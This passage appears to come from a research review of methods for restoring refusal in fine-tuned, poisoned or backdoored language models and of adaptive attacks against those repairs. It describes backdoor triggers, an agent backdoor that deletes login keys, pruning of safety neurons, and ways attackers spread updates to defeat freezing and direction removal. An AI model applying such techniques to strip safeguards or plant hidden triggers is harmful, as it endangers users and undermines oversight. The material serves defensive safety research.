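To train these networks, Arazzi and colleagues made 10 adapters for each of eight fields, such as medicine and law. Each adapter had two versions, one trained on the field's data alone and one trained on the same data plus safety examples. The networks learned to turn the weights of the unsafe version into those of the safe one. One network makes cautious changes that preserve expertise, and another makes stronger changes that restore more refusal. A third network chooses a number g between 0 and 1 for each weight matrix and blends the two results:

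new weights = (1 − g) × cautious version + g × strong version

With g = 0.25, a weight of 0.40 in the cautious version and 0.80 in the strong one becomes 0.50.

Across seven models of 7 to 72 billion parameters, NeWTral reduced average attack success on harmful requests from about 70% to 13%, compared with 1.4% for adapters trained with safety data from the start. The translated adapters scored 88% on "knowledge fidelity", a measure of how closely their answers to ordinary questions resemble those of the original adapters. Their share of correct answers fell by 3.7 percentage points on average. The method also worked on 12 of 14 adapters from a public site.

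The results support choosing a different correction for each adapter. Arazzi and colleagues found that the changes that made adapters safe pointed in almost unrelated directions from one field to another. Two earlier methods that estimate a single safety subspace removed 14% and 19% of the attack success in their adapters, while NeWTral removed 85%. When the researchers left an entire field out of training, the share of unsafe answers in that field rose by at most 6.7 percentage points.

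To use NeWTral, a user needs no safety data, trigger or clean adapter, but someone must first train a translator for the same base model on pairs of safe and unsafe adapters. The base models in these tests had no safety training, so NeWTral added refusal behaviour rather than restoring it. The translator is not trained to remove triggers, and Arazzi and colleagues exclude from their main claim publishers who design an adapter to defeat it.

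### Assumptions and tests compared

The table sets out what each method needs beyond the suspicious weights and some ordinary data, and which behaviour the researchers tested.

| Method | Further knowledge or material needed | Damage tested | Main safety measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeCNIP | Harmful requests, and the real trigger's success rate to set a threshold | Trigger makes the model answer harmful requests | Harmful answers with the trigger or similar strings |
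| Planted backdoors | A correct guess about the backdoor's behaviour | Insults, refusal of harmless requests, malicious code | Response to the trigger |
| Curvature-guided repair | Probably prompts that contain the trigger | Malicious responses to a trigger | Response to the trigger |
| Removal of one direction per adapter module | A trusted base model | Malicious output such as harmful commands or links | Response to the trigger |
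| NeWTral | A translator trained on pairs of adapters for the same base model | Missing refusal, with no trigger | Harmful answers without a trigger |

DeCNIP uses the backdoors most relevant to judging whether a repair restores safety, because their triggers switch refusal off. NeWTral's measure of ordinary refusal is the most relevant, but its tests include no backdoors. Testing the same repaired model both ways would require only one more set of harmful requests, without the trigger.

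## Retraining only the safety neurons, compared with ordinary safety training

A defender who has neither a clean copy of a model nor the trigger of its backdoor can still train the model to refuse, since this takes only harmful requests paired with refusals. Selective training restricts which weights the training can change:

new w = w − m × learning rate × gradient

The mask *m* is again 1 for weights in the chosen neurons. If the learning rate times the gradient is 0.02, a weight of 0.50 drops to 0.48 inside a chosen neuron and stays at 0.50 elsewhere. Ordinary safety training uses the same data and requires no search for neurons, so selective training is worth the extra work only if it gives better results.

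### SN-Tune: 50 refusals and one pass

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, introduced a method called SN-Tune. Their "neuron" is a row or column of any weight matrix, in attention as well as feed-forward blocks. They score a neuron on a harmful request by how much its layer's output changes without it:

importance = ‖output without the neuron − output with it‖

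A neuron counts as a safety neuron only if its importance exceeds a threshold on every request in the sample. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 8,912 neurons met this criterion with 10 requests, 2,329 with 200 and 2,314 with 800, so a few hundred requests are enough for a stable list.

The rule takes no account of harmless requests, so it could also select neurons that matter for any text. A deactivation test suggests this is a minor problem. Switching off the selected neurons, about 0.5% of the total, raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's average attack success rate from 4.2% to 87.2%, whereas switching off random neurons raised it to 6.0%. General knowledge scores fell by less than half a point and school mathematics scores by about three points.

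The training makes a single pass through only 50 documents in which a model refuses harmful questions, with a learning rate of 0.000001. The table gives attack success rates in per cent, averaged over direct requests and three automated jailbreak methods. Circuit breakers, the only other defence in the study, disrupt a model's internal states when it starts to write a harmful answer.

| Model | Before | SN-Tune | Circuit breakers |
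|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 93.5 | 3.0 | 5.3 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 65.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 70.8 | 4.5 | 10.0 |
| Llama-2-7B, base version | 98.8 | 5.3 | 90.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, base version | 100.0 | 13.5 | 92.5 |
| Mistral-7B, base version | 100.0 | 13.8 | 87.5 |

Scores on general knowledge, science questions and mathematics rose or stayed within half a point. But none of the six models had been backdoored or poisoned. The first three were ordinary chat models vulnerable to jailbreaks, and the other three had never had safety training.

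The results also depend on stopping early. After ten passes through the 50 documents, the base version of Llama-2-7B gave no harmful answers, but its average ability score had dropped from 29.8 to zero. Three passes at a tenth of the usual learning rate still left it at 6.8. Freezing more than 99% of the weights was not enough to protect the model's skills, and the short training probably protected them more. Zhao and colleagues didn't train all the weights, or an equal number of random neurons, on the same 50 documents, so we can't tell from their results whether the choice of neurons mattered.

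RSN-Tune, a variant of SN-Tune, gives better evidence that the choice of neurons can matter, although it is meant to prevent the loss of safety behaviour rather than restore it. Before the model is fine-tuned on another task, RSN-Tune trains only the safety neurons that aren't also important for Wikipedia text. After fine-tuning on school mathematics, Mistral-7B-Instruct answered 79% of harmful requests with neither method, 72% with SN-Tune and 41% with RSN-Tune. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, the figures were 41%, 38% and 26%. Mathematics accuracy hardly differed between the versions. Zhao and colleagues attribute the remaining harmful answers to a shortage of safety neurons that ordinary text doesn't use, which fits the overlap between safety and helpfulness that Chen and colleagues had found.

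### NeST: one update for each group of neurons

Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *NeST*, do compare harmful with harmless prompts when they select neurons. They work on feed-forward blocks and treat a unit's gate and its input projection as two separate neurons. The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the model on both kinds of prompt and record each neuron's highest activation over the tokens of each prompt.
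2. In each layer, train a linear probe to tell the two kinds apart. The probe assigns every neuron a weight.
3. Keep the neurons whose weight is positive and more than three standard deviations above the layer's average.
4. Group the neurons that respond to the same prompts.
5. Train one update for each group and add it to the weights of every neuron in that group.

Grouping keeps the number of trainable parameters very low. Suppose a layer has 60 chosen neurons with 4,096 input weights each. Training them separately would adjust 245,760 numbers, while training them in three groups, each with one shared update, would adjust 12,288. In a small Llama model, neurons in the same group also tended to have similar gradients, so sharing an update limits training less than one might expect.

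The probe finds neurons that respond to harmful content, but Lee and colleagues found that a model can recognise such content without any safety training. NeST may therefore be training harm-detecting neurons to produce refusals, rather than repairing neurons that once produced them, though this could work just as well for a defender.

The training data consists of 20,000 examples, half of them direct harmful requests with refusals and half reasoning questions with helpful answers. The model goes through them five times. Behrouzi and colleagues then tested ten undamaged chat models on 1,000 jailbreak prompts of a kind not in the training data. They scored the responses with two safety classifiers, and the scores differ greatly between the two. The table gives averages over the ten models.

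| | Trainable parameters (millions) | Attack success, Qwen3Guard (%) | Attack success, Llama Guard 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0 | 44.5 | 17.0 |
| All weights | 7,617 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| LoRA | 4.1 | 7.6 | 4.4 |
| SN-Tune | 115.8 | 50.4 | 11.2 |
| NeST | 0.4 | 1.1 | 3.9 |

NeST comes close to training all the weights with either classifier, which is impressive for 400,000 parameters. Its lead over LoRA shrinks from 6.5 points to half a point with Llama Guard, and LoRA did better on four of the ten models. The researchers had also limited LoRA to a rank of 1, far below the rank of 16 in several other trials, to keep the number of parameters close to NeST's. (The counts they give range from 0.5 million for a model with 7 billion weights to 18.8 million for one with 14 billion, so the settings probably weren't uniform.)

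The poor result for SN-Tune is only weak evidence against the original method, because the version tested in Phi-4-mini trained 599 million parameters, about 16% of the model, whereas SN-Tune's designers describe selecting less than 1%.

NeST made models safer when its training was less constrained. With Qwen3Guard as the classifier, lowering the threshold in step 3 from three standard deviations to two reduced average attack success from 1.1% to 0.5%. Giving every neuron its own update reduced it to 0.3% but required 13 times as many parameters. The main advantage of a small, tightly grouped selection is therefore that it needs fewer parameters.

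The usual argument for selective training is that it preserves skills, but NeST does this only fairly well. Average accuracy fell from 61.2% to 60.3% on school mathematics, from 74.0% to 69.1% on science questions and from 60.9% to 57.2% on general knowledge. Behrouzi and colleagues don't give these scores for LoRA or for training all the weights, so their results can't show whether NeST preserves skills better than those methods.

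The reported over-refusal rate is just 0.9%, but it was measured on the collection of reasoning questions that supplied the harmless half of the training data. A model could pass this test by learning to answer anything that looks like a reasoning exercise. Harmless requests that sound dangerous would be a much better test.

### Reusing the selection on fine-tuned models

Behrouzi and colleagues also tried NeST on ten published models that other developers had fine-tuned from the same base models for purposes such as medicine, finance and role play. They reused the base models' lists of neurons and groups but trained new updates for each fine-tuned model. A defender can therefore reuse the choice of neurons but still has to do the safety training for each model.

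Average attack success was 44.5% in the base models, 53.8% in the fine-tuned ones and 0.8% after NeST. Fine-tuning caused only about nine of the 53 points that NeST removed, and the rest was already present in the base models. Fine-tuning one model for Russian even made it safer than its base. The trial thus mostly shows that NeST can make fine-tuned models more resistant to attack, though it evidently also repairs the mild damage from fine-tuning.

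Behrouzi and colleagues don't report how well the repaired models still perform on medical or financial tasks, though keeping those abilities is the reason to repair the models instead of going back to the base model. They also didn't try LoRA or full training on these ten models. As far as the study indicates, none of the developers had poisoned their data.

### SafeSeek: training the backdoor's own neurons

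Yu and colleagues tested selective training on backdoored models. They used clean data to train only the circuit that SafeSeek's masks had identified as able to run the backdoor. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, attack success fell from 100% to 0.0% on both familiar data and a second dataset. In Qwen3-8B, it fell from about 99% to 0.0%. Deleting neurons from Qwen3-8B had been less effective on the second dataset, where the backdoor still worked 5.5% of the time.

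An ordinary LoRA adapter did as well as selective training. Both reduced attack success to 0.0%, and mathematics accuracy afterwards was 68.8% in Llama and 82.3% in Qwen with LoRA, compared with 68.4% and 81.8% with selective training. The starting attack success rates match those of the backdoor that makes a model refuse harmless requests, so the trial apparently didn't involve restoring lost refusals.

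Yu and colleagues say the advantage of their method is that it trains few parameters. They give the share as about 1% of the model in the main text, but as 2.0% for Llama and 5.8% for Qwen in the appendix. They count LoRA as changing all the weights, which is fair once the adapter has been merged. But at rank 16, which the study used to plant the backdoors, the parameters trained in a LoRA adapter amount to less than 1% of the model's weights, so LoRA trains fewer parameters than their method does.

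In a second trial, the researchers trained healthy models to be more helpful and measured how much safety they lost. Llama's rate of harmless answers on AdvBench fell from 95.0% to 94.0% with SafeSeek and to 89.3% with LoRA, though the appendix gives the figures after training as 93.8% and 89.8%. Qwen's rate fell from 100% to 99.2% with SafeSeek and to 97.6% with LoRA. Both models also scored about one point higher in mathematics with SafeSeek than with LoRA.

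The paper describes the method in two opposite ways, so it is hard to tell what this comparison supports. In the methods section, training changes only the circuit, but the abstract describes "excluding this circuit during helpfulness fine-tuning". If the researchers froze the safety circuit, the result is a good argument for protecting safety neurons during later training, but it doesn't show whether training only those neurons can repair them.

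### Ordinary retraining with ten to fifty examples

The strongest evidence for ordinary safety training comes from Guo and colleagues, who weakened the safety of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by fine-tuning them on harmless instructions. After fine-tuning on 100 instructions, training on 10 safety examples brought attack success back to 0% in both models. After 5,000 instructions, 50 safety examples were enough. Before this second repair, the Llama models had answered between 31% and 75% of harmful requests, depending on how the researchers had trained them.

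This retraining involved no search for neurons. The table shows its side effects in the models given about 10,000 examples of extra safety training before the damage. The figures are accuracy in per cent, and BoolQ is a test of yes-or-no questions about short texts.

| Model, and how the 5,000-example damage occurred | General knowledge, before recovery | After | BoolQ, before recovery | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
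| Llama, training all weights | 27.6 | 28.1 | 66.5 | 55.8 |
| Llama, LoRA | 63.2 | 63.6 | 85.2 | 85.2 |
| Qwen, training all weights | 48.5 | 50.7 | 78.6 | 65.5 |
| Qwen, LoRA | 70.5 | 71.4 | 86.9 | 86.3 |

The LoRA rows matter most in practice because those models were still useful after fine-tuning, and they regained refusal with almost no loss of performance. In the first row, fine-tuning had already ruined the model by lowering its general knowledge score from 63% towards the 25% expected from guessing, so there would be little reason to restore its safety behaviour.

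These results cover only models damaged by harmless data, not models trained to give harmful answers. Guo and colleagues had also given the models extra safety training beforehand, which may have made refusal easier to restore, as it apparently did in their test of the apology prefix. They don't report over-refusal after recovery, though a model trained on so few examples could simply learn to refuse more often in general.

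### Retraining models that someone has misaligned on purpose

Deliberate damage is harder to undo. In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) used six common fine-tuning methods to train models on up to 390 harmful questions and answers. They then tried to restore safety in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B with the same methods, and tested the results on 1,900 harmful questions. Their main safety dataset had 950 examples, 19 times as many as Guo and colleagues needed.

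Direct preference optimisation (DPO) generally restored the most safety, but it was less successful against damage done with LoRA and noticeably reduced Llama's general ability. The other methods restored part of the lost safety in most cases. Retraining sometimes made Llama less safe if the original attack had been weak. Gemma resisted five of the six attacks, and three of the retraining methods then made these nearly intact models less safe.

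The training data may explain some of this. Zhang and colleagues point out that the preferred answer in a safety dataset only has to be more benign than the rejected one. It may be a mild answer to a question that a safe model would refuse, and training on such answers could weaken refusal. Guo and colleagues instead used explicit refusals written by GPT-4o. So the number of safety examples is a poor guide to how well retraining will work, and a defender should read the examples before using them.

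Over five rounds of attack and repair on Llama, general ability declined modestly, and each repair left the model somewhat less safe than the one before. Each new attack also did less damage than the last. None of the six methods selects neurons, so the study can't show whether selecting them would have avoided these side effects.

### Planting and removing a second backdoor in agents

A backdoor in an AI agent can affect its actions as well as its text. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, trained Qwen3-8B to use tools such as e-mail and banking, and planted backdoors in it. In one example, a request in Arabic makes the agent delete a directory of login keys before it does what the user asked.

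Their defender can't train the agent to ignore a trigger they don't know, so they plant a second backdoor with a known trigger and train the agent to ignore that one, hoping the first will disappear too. Li and Kim also planted their own backdoors, but used them to find the neurons to edit, whereas this defence uses only ordinary fine-tuning.

Across 115 experiments, planting the second backdoor erased about 56% of the original ones before any safety training had taken place. In other runs, the original backdoor survived fully or in part, or its trigger set off the defender's planted action instead. After training the agent to ignore the second trigger, the original backdoor worked less than 5% of the time in 35 of 40 runs. The simpler version of this training lowered the agents' performance on ordinary tasks by about four percentage points.

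Backdoors were harder to erase when an agent had several. When it had two to four, planting another erased only about 36%. But if the defender knew one trigger and trained the agent to ignore it, 52 of 60 measurements on the other backdoors fell below 5%.

These numbers probably overstate how well the method works. All the backdoors were built the same way, with the agent announcing the trigger in a phrase such as "Magic location detected!" before acting. A real attacker's backdoor would be less like the defender's. The main results also lack a control in which the second round of training contains no backdoor, so some of the 56% may be due to further training of any kind. A cleared backdoor can also leave traces. In one version of the training, agents still announced the defender's trigger every time but no longer carried out the action.

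### What choosing neurons adds

Training only the safety neurons saves storage. NeST's updates need about 400,000 numbers per model, so a company with hundreds of fine-tuned models could keep a separate safety update for each. It saves much less time, because every training example still has to pass through the whole network. SN-Tune took two to four minutes and circuit breakers took 21 to 43, but SN-Tune used only 50 safety documents, while circuit breakers normally use about 4,000. Ordinary training on 50 refusals should also be quick, and it avoids the half hour SafeSeek takes to find its masks.

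Retraining only the safety neurons makes a model safer than training a very small LoRA adapter does, at least by one classifier's count, but no safer than training all the weights. Careful selection also added little to SLDR's results.

The case for retraining only selected neurons would be much stronger if it preserved more of the skill a defender wants to keep. Only SafeSeek's backdoor trial compares skills after selective and ordinary repair of the same compromised model, and ordinary repair with LoRA scored half a point higher in mathematics. None of these studies takes a poisoned model with a useful new skill and compares training chosen neurons, random neurons, an adapter and all the weights on the same refusals. Until one does, a defender whose model has lost refusal through harmless fine-tuning should probably start with ordinary training on a few dozen well-written refusals, then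 check for over-refusal.

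## Tests against an attacker who expects the repair

In most repair trials, researchers damage a model in a standard way and then apply their method. A real attacker could read about the method first and train the model so that the repair fails, which researchers call an adaptive attack. Lee and colleagues tested two defences against such attackers. One freezes the layers where patching had restored refusal, and the other removes the strongest part of a harmful update. Neither acts on individual neurons, but both assume, as neuron-level repair does, that a defender who finds where the damage took effect will know what to protect or fix.

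### Freezing the layers where refusal returned

Freezing suits a company that runs the fine-tuning itself and can choose which weights to train on a customer's data. Lee and colleagues froze every layer up to the depth at which a clean running state had restored refusal. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, these were the first 18 of 32 layers (0 to 17). The attacker knew about the freeze and trained only the layers above it on 100 harmful examples.

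Afterwards, none of the six models refused more than 3% of harmful requests. Freezing the same number of layers at the other end of the network didn't preserve refusal either. The freeze did make some answers less harmful. In OLMo-2-13B, a safety classifier judged 23% to 63% of answers unsafe with the freeze and 89% to 95% without it. In Llama, about 90% were still unsafe with the freeze. Many of the safer answers repeated the request and added that it was illegal or unethical, without declining it.

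The result doesn't depend on using LoRA, because training all the unfrozen weights in Llama removed refusal just as completely. It also doesn't depend on the choice of layers. SPPFT, an earlier defence, freezes a band of middle layers. When the bands published for four models were frozen, the refusal rate after training was between 0% and 19%, about the same as when an equally wide band elsewhere was frozen. The original tests of SPPFT used backdoor data and ordinary instructions, which are easier to defend against than training on openly harmful answers.

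Freezing individual weights had already given a similar result. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) ranked the individual weights of Llama-2-7B-Chat (which they call neurons) by their importance for refusal. They froze the top-ranked weights and fine-tuned the rest on harmless instructions. After 10 examples, the attack success rate was 53% with nothing frozen and 23% with two thirds of the weights frozen. After 100 examples, the rates were 94% and 89%. They suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways around the original safety mechanism.

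### Where the damage moved

Lee and colleagues looked for such a detour by repeating their patching experiment on Llama with different numbers of layers frozen. The table gives the layer at which a clean state restored refusal in each of three training runs. With no layers frozen, it was layer 15, slightly lower than the layer 17 they had found in a separate set of runs.

| Layers frozen during the attack | Layer at which refusal returned |
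|---|---|
| None | 15, 15, 15 |
| 0 to 5 | 15, 15, 15 |
| 0 to 11 | 18, 15, 18 |
| 0 to 17 | 28, 27, 27 |
| 0 to 23 | 29, 30, 29 or later |
| 0 to 27 | 30, 30 or later, after 30 |

Some of this movement is inevitable. The attacked model is identical to the original in the frozen layers, so patching them changes nothing and refusal can only return in a higher layer. But with layers 0 to 17 frozen, the attacker could have done the damage in layer 18, and refusal didn't return until layer 27 or 28. In the other five models, refusal returned closer to the boundary, between two and nine layers above it.

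Lee and colleagues confirmed the new location by patching in the opposite direction. When they put the attacked Llama's state into the clean model at layer 28, refusal fell from at least 93% to zero. Using the state of a harmlessly fine-tuned model instead left refusal at 78% or more. The attack's changes also became more concentrated as more of the model was frozen. The total update shrank to 55% of its unrestricted size, while the average change to each matrix still being trained grew by 57%.

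Limiting the attacker to training only the top layer preserved much of the refusal behaviour in just two of the six models. Refusal stayed between 66% and 73% in OLMo-2-7B and above 90% in OLMo-2-13B, but fell to 13% or less in the other four. A company that imposes this limit probably can't offer customers much useful fine-tuning.

### Small amounts of harmful data

The freeze worked much better when the attack used little harmful data. In Llama, it kept refusal at 91% to 96% after an attack with five harmful examples. It still worked with ten examples but had failed by 25. OLMo-2-7B kept at least 95% of its refusals after 25 examples, and two other models kept part of theirs.

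Lee and colleagues also tried datasets of 100 examples that were mostly harmless, like those a careless customer might upload. The table gives Llama's refusal rates as percentage ranges over three runs.

| Harmful share of the data | No freeze | Layers 0 to 17 frozen | Same number frozen at the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0–10 | 74–92 | 2–6 |
| 15% | 0–2 | 8–14 | 0–2 |
| 35% | 0–2 | 0–4 | 0–2 |

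The model learned the harmless task almost as well with the freeze as without it. Freezing is therefore a reasonable precaution against accidental contamination, but an attacker can add more harmful examples.

Lee and colleagues describe the limit as a harmful fraction, but the number of harmful examples may matter more. Five per cent of this dataset is only five examples, and the freeze also held when the data consisted of just five harmful examples. In Souly and colleagues' backdoor experiments, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share. If the same is true here, a customer with 10,000 examples could accidentally defeat the freeze even if only 1% of them were harmful.

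### Removing the strongest directions of an update

The second defence repairs a model after the attack. It splits each matrix of the update into simple parts by singular value decomposition:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each part responds to one pattern in the input (v) and writes one pattern to the output (u). The singular value σ measures the part's strength, and the parts come in order from strongest to weakest. Take a two-by-two update:

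[3, 1; 1, 3] = [2, 2; 2, 2] + [1, −1; −1, 1]

The first part has a singular value of 4 and responds to the sum of the two inputs, while the second has a singular value of 2 and responds to their difference. Researchers measure a part's share of the update by its squared singular value, so the first part has 16/20, or 80%, of the total. Removing it leaves [1, −1; −1, 1]. If fine-tuning taught a model to comply mainly through one or two strong parts, removing them should restore refusal and keep much of the rest of the update.

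Lee and colleagues removed the two strongest directions from updates trained on 5 to 100 harmful examples. Refusal returned to between 76% and 100% in all four models they tested, and over-refusal didn't rise. Removing two random directions never brought refusal above 26%, though the comparison is uneven because random directions usually carry less of the update.

That success depended on how the attacker had trained the model. In the first attacks, training changed only the attention matrices and ended after three passes through the data. When Lee and colleagues also adapted Llama's feed-forward matrices, the repair restored 74% of the original refusal rate instead of 99%. After eight passes, it restored only 35%. Any customer might make these changes without trying to defeat a repair.

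An attacker who tried to defeat the repair spread the update almost evenly over the adapter's 16 directions, so the two strongest made up 15% of the total instead of about 60%. After the repair, Llama refused nothing and gave unsafe answers to at least 94% of harmful requests.

Removing four directions gave better results on mixed data. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned Llama nine times on 100 examples, of which 5%, 15% or 35% were harmful. Removing the four strongest directions restored refusal to between 98% and 100% every time, without raising over-refusal. However, these attacks were not designed to evade the repair. If an attacker spreads an update evenly over 16 directions, removing four leaves about three quarters of it.

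A defender would also want to remove as few directions as possible to keep the new skill. The smallest number that worked ranged from one to four, with no sign in the singular values of which it would be. Even when only that many are removed, it is unclear how much of the skill the models keep, because they retained 98% of their improvement in predicting the reference answers but only 28% of their improvement in how closely their own answers matched those answers.

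### Five checks for a defence

Lee and colleagues draw five checks from these failures:

1. Tell the attacker about the defence. Both freezing and top-two removal looked useful until the attacker trained around them.
2. Report the range in which the defence works, including the number of harmful examples at which it fails.
3. Test harmless requests too. Adding the clean model's refusal direction back to an attacked Qwen model raised refusal to 98%, but the model then also refused 66% of harmless requests.
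4. Compare the repair with a cruder change of the same size. A projection like Safe LoRA's restored refusal to at least 94% after the spread-out attack, but so did shrinking the whole update to 8% of its size.
5. Give the defender a way to notice failure. A detector based on how evenly an update is spread caught all three spread-out attacks, but only 3 of the 14 cases in which top-two removal failed. Ten of the 11 it missed were ordinary fine-tunes.

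The fourth check also shows that shrinking the update could still repair Llama after the attack, which was built to defeat only top-two removal. But those updates contained nothing worth keeping, and a repair that discards 92% of an update would probably also discard most of any useful skill the update had taught.

The adaptive attacks on weight repair used only one model and took all their harmful examples from one dataset. They don't show how easily an attacker could defeat a neuron transplant, and the transplant trials included no informed attacker.

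### The best place to edit

The same problem had come up three years earlier in research on editing facts in language models. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) studied 652 facts known to GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. To locate a fact such as the city where the Space Needle stands, they disturbed the model's representation of the words "Space Needle", then restored the original activations a few layers at a time. The layers that brought "Seattle" back seemed to hold the fact. They then used the editing method ROME to change the fact at various layers.

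Locating a fact did little to predict where an edit would work. At layer 6, where ROME normally makes its edits, the correlation between how strongly the layer seemed to hold the fact and how well the edit worked was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the fact's location raised this to 94.8%. Most layers had little variation to explain, since ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer except the last. But that also means an edit could succeed at almost any layer, regardless of where the fact seemed to be.

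Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, showed that successfully changing a behaviour by editing part of a model is weak evidence that the behaviour is located in that part. They tried to make a 7-billion-parameter model's answers more truthful by editing 16 of its 1,024 attention heads. With a standard edit, 16 heads selected using a probe did far better than random ones. When they instead trained the best possible edit for each set, random sets often did as well as the selected heads, and about as well as editing all the heads. Five of 24 randomly chosen heads were each enough to get a similar result when edited alone.

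The same doubt applies to the neurons that SN-Tune and NeST train. This partly helps a repairer, because a repair can work without finding the exact site of the damage. But an attack can also work without changing particular neurons, which may be why freezing half of a model had so little effect.

### Refusal that depends on few neurons

A successful repair may not last if someone else can edit the weights afterwards. Disabling very few neurons can remove refusal, so a repair that puts refusal back into a few neurons could leave it as easy to remove as before. This matters mainly when a company publishes the repaired model rather than keeping its weights private.

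Ordinary safety training is not enough to protect a model from an attacker who can prune its safety neurons. Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Neuron of Failure*, tested Qwen2.5-7B on 313 harmful requests. Preference-based safety training reduced harmful answers from 14 to zero. After an attacker pruned the safety neurons, the model gave 245 harmful answers with this training and 279 without it. A test that doesn't alter the weights would miss this weakness.

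SN-Tune did no better, with 273 harmful answers after pruning. But in this study it had hardly changed the intact model, so the result is weak evidence of how easily someone could remove refusal after SN-Tune had worked.

### Training refusal to survive missing neurons

Xie and colleagues propose training a model to refuse while its most important safety neurons are switched off. Their method, Distributed Safety Alignment (DSA), has four steps:

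1. Rank the feed-forward neurons by how much harder it would be for the model to produce a refusal without them.
2. Switch off the top 8,000 for the whole of training.
3. At each training step, also switch off a random 15% of the remaining activations, so that refusal doesn't settle in another small group.
4. Train the feed-forward weights on refusals of harmful requests and normal answers to harmless ones, then switch everything back on.

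Step 3 scales up the remaining activations to keep the average signal the same. An activation of 1.7 becomes zero 15% of the time and 1.7/0.85 = 2.0 otherwise.

Mask2Shield, from Ying, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Mask2Shield*, also switches off safety neurons during training, but only while the model learns to refuse harmful requests. On harmless requests, all the neurons stay on and the model learns to match a frozen copy of its original self:

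loss = 5 × (error on refusals, safety neurons off) + 0.5 × (difference from the original on harmless requests)

Both groups tested their models by pruning safety neurons after training. Ying and colleagues let the attacker choose a new set of neurons in the defended model, which is a much harder test than pruning the neurons already missing during training. Across ten models, they report 80 to 279 successful attacks out of 313 before the defence and 1 to 44 after it. The table gives the number of successful attacks for five models in both studies.

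| Model | Original, DSA study | With DSA | Original, Mask2Shield study | With Mask2Shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 279 | 9 | 279 | 35 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 270 | 18 | 270 | 44 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 176 | 7 | 236 | 7 |
| Gemma-7B | 62 | 11 | 210 | 30 |
| Phi-4 | 273 | 3 | 273 | 1 |

The two studies took their pruning attack from the same source, but their figures for the original Gemma differ more than threefold. The table is therefore stronger evidence that each method works than that either one is better.

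The low numbers come from working models. After pruning, Qwen2.5-7B with DSA still answered every harmless request in the test and scored as well as before on school mathematics. With Mask2Shield, an attacker who pruned more neurons mostly damaged the model. In Llama-3.2-1B, removing the top 5% of neurons produced 18 harmful answers and left about a third of responses unusable, and removing 10% left every response unusable.

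Mask2Shield also reduced the success of a second attack, which chooses neurons differently and prunes them in five rounds. After the last round, the attack's success rate on AdvBench averaged 96% on undefended models and was at most 6% on the four defended ones.

It is less clear how much of the benefit comes from spreading refusal over more neurons. Ying and colleagues repeated their training with parts of the method left out and counted successful attacks out of 313:

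| Training | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No neurons switched off | 220 | 120 | 225 |
| Random neurons switched off | 209 | 103 | 217 |
| Safety neurons off, no training on harmless requests | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Full method | 2 | 7 | 4 |

Here the result depends almost entirely on which neurons are chosen. The third version is not a practical alternative, because its answers to 27 to 73 of 100 school mathematics problems contained refusal phrases. But when Xie and colleagues ran a similar test on Qwen2.5-7B, training with no neurons switched off, or with only one of the two kinds of disruption, cut successful attacks from 279 to between 21 and 38. The full method cut them to 9, so at least 89% of the improvement didn't require combining the two kinds of disruption. The two research groups used different data and trained different weights, which may explain why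 their results differ.

Both methods change far more weights than a neuron-level repair does. DSA trains about 75% of the model's weights and Mask2Shield trains all of them, though each takes less than an hour for most of the models tested. DSA maintained or slightly improved scores on general benchmarks. Mask2Shield lowered Gemma's accuracy on school mathematics from 33% to 26% and Phi-4's from 90% to 88%.

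Spreading refusal over more neurons also doesn't protect against every change to a model's internals. With the refusal direction removed from its running state, Qwen2.5-7B gave 289 harmful answers with DSA and 299 without it. This is perhaps unsurprising, since any number of neurons can write along the same direction. In Llama-3.2-3B, however, DSA cut the number from 133 to 17.

Neither group started with a poisoned or backdoored model. A defender would have to repair such a model first, and the extra training might not work as well on the repaired model. They also didn't test whether refusal survives further training on harmful examples. Ying and colleagues list retraining among the attacks they left out, although it is the usual way to remove refusal.

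## What the measurements of restored safety leave out

The main evidence in most repair trials is the attack success rate. A low rate shows that the model seldom gives answers that the test counts as successful attacks, but its other answers could be normal, reworded versions of the attacker's answer, or nonsense.

### Counting one exact sentence

When a backdoor has a fixed output, the simplest way to score a repair is exact matching. A program searches each answer for the attacker's sentence and counts any answer without it as a success for the repair.

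In an independent replication of two removal methods, counting only the exact backdoor response overstated how well the first method worked. The backdoored models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, answered any prompt containing "Current Year: 2024" with "I am sorry. I can not help with that". The first method switches off the attention heads that contribute most to the backdoor. With 32 heads off, the exact sentence appeared in 65% of Llama's answers to triggered prompts, down from nearly 100%. But many of the other answers began "We are sorry" or refused in some other way. In total, about 99% of the answers were still refusals, so the repair had mostly changed their wording.

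The second method subtracts a vector from the running state at one layer. Layer 20 was the best layer in Llama by exact matching, with the attack success rate falling below 5%, but about 70% of the answers there were "Sorry. I can not help with that." Subtracting the vector at layer 11 produced about ten times as many good answers, so a defender relying on exact matching would have chosen a much worse layer.

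A better measure compares the model's good answers with those it gives when there is no trigger:

behavioural attack success = 1 − (share of good answers with the trigger, after repair) / (share of good answers without the trigger)

At its best layer, Llama gave good answers to 30.5% of triggered prompts, against an expected 65.6%. The behavioural rate was therefore 54% for Llama, compared with 72% for Qwen, which means the method removed 46% of the backdoor's effect in Llama and 28% in Qwen. Measured by exact matching, it had appeared to remove 95% and 75%.

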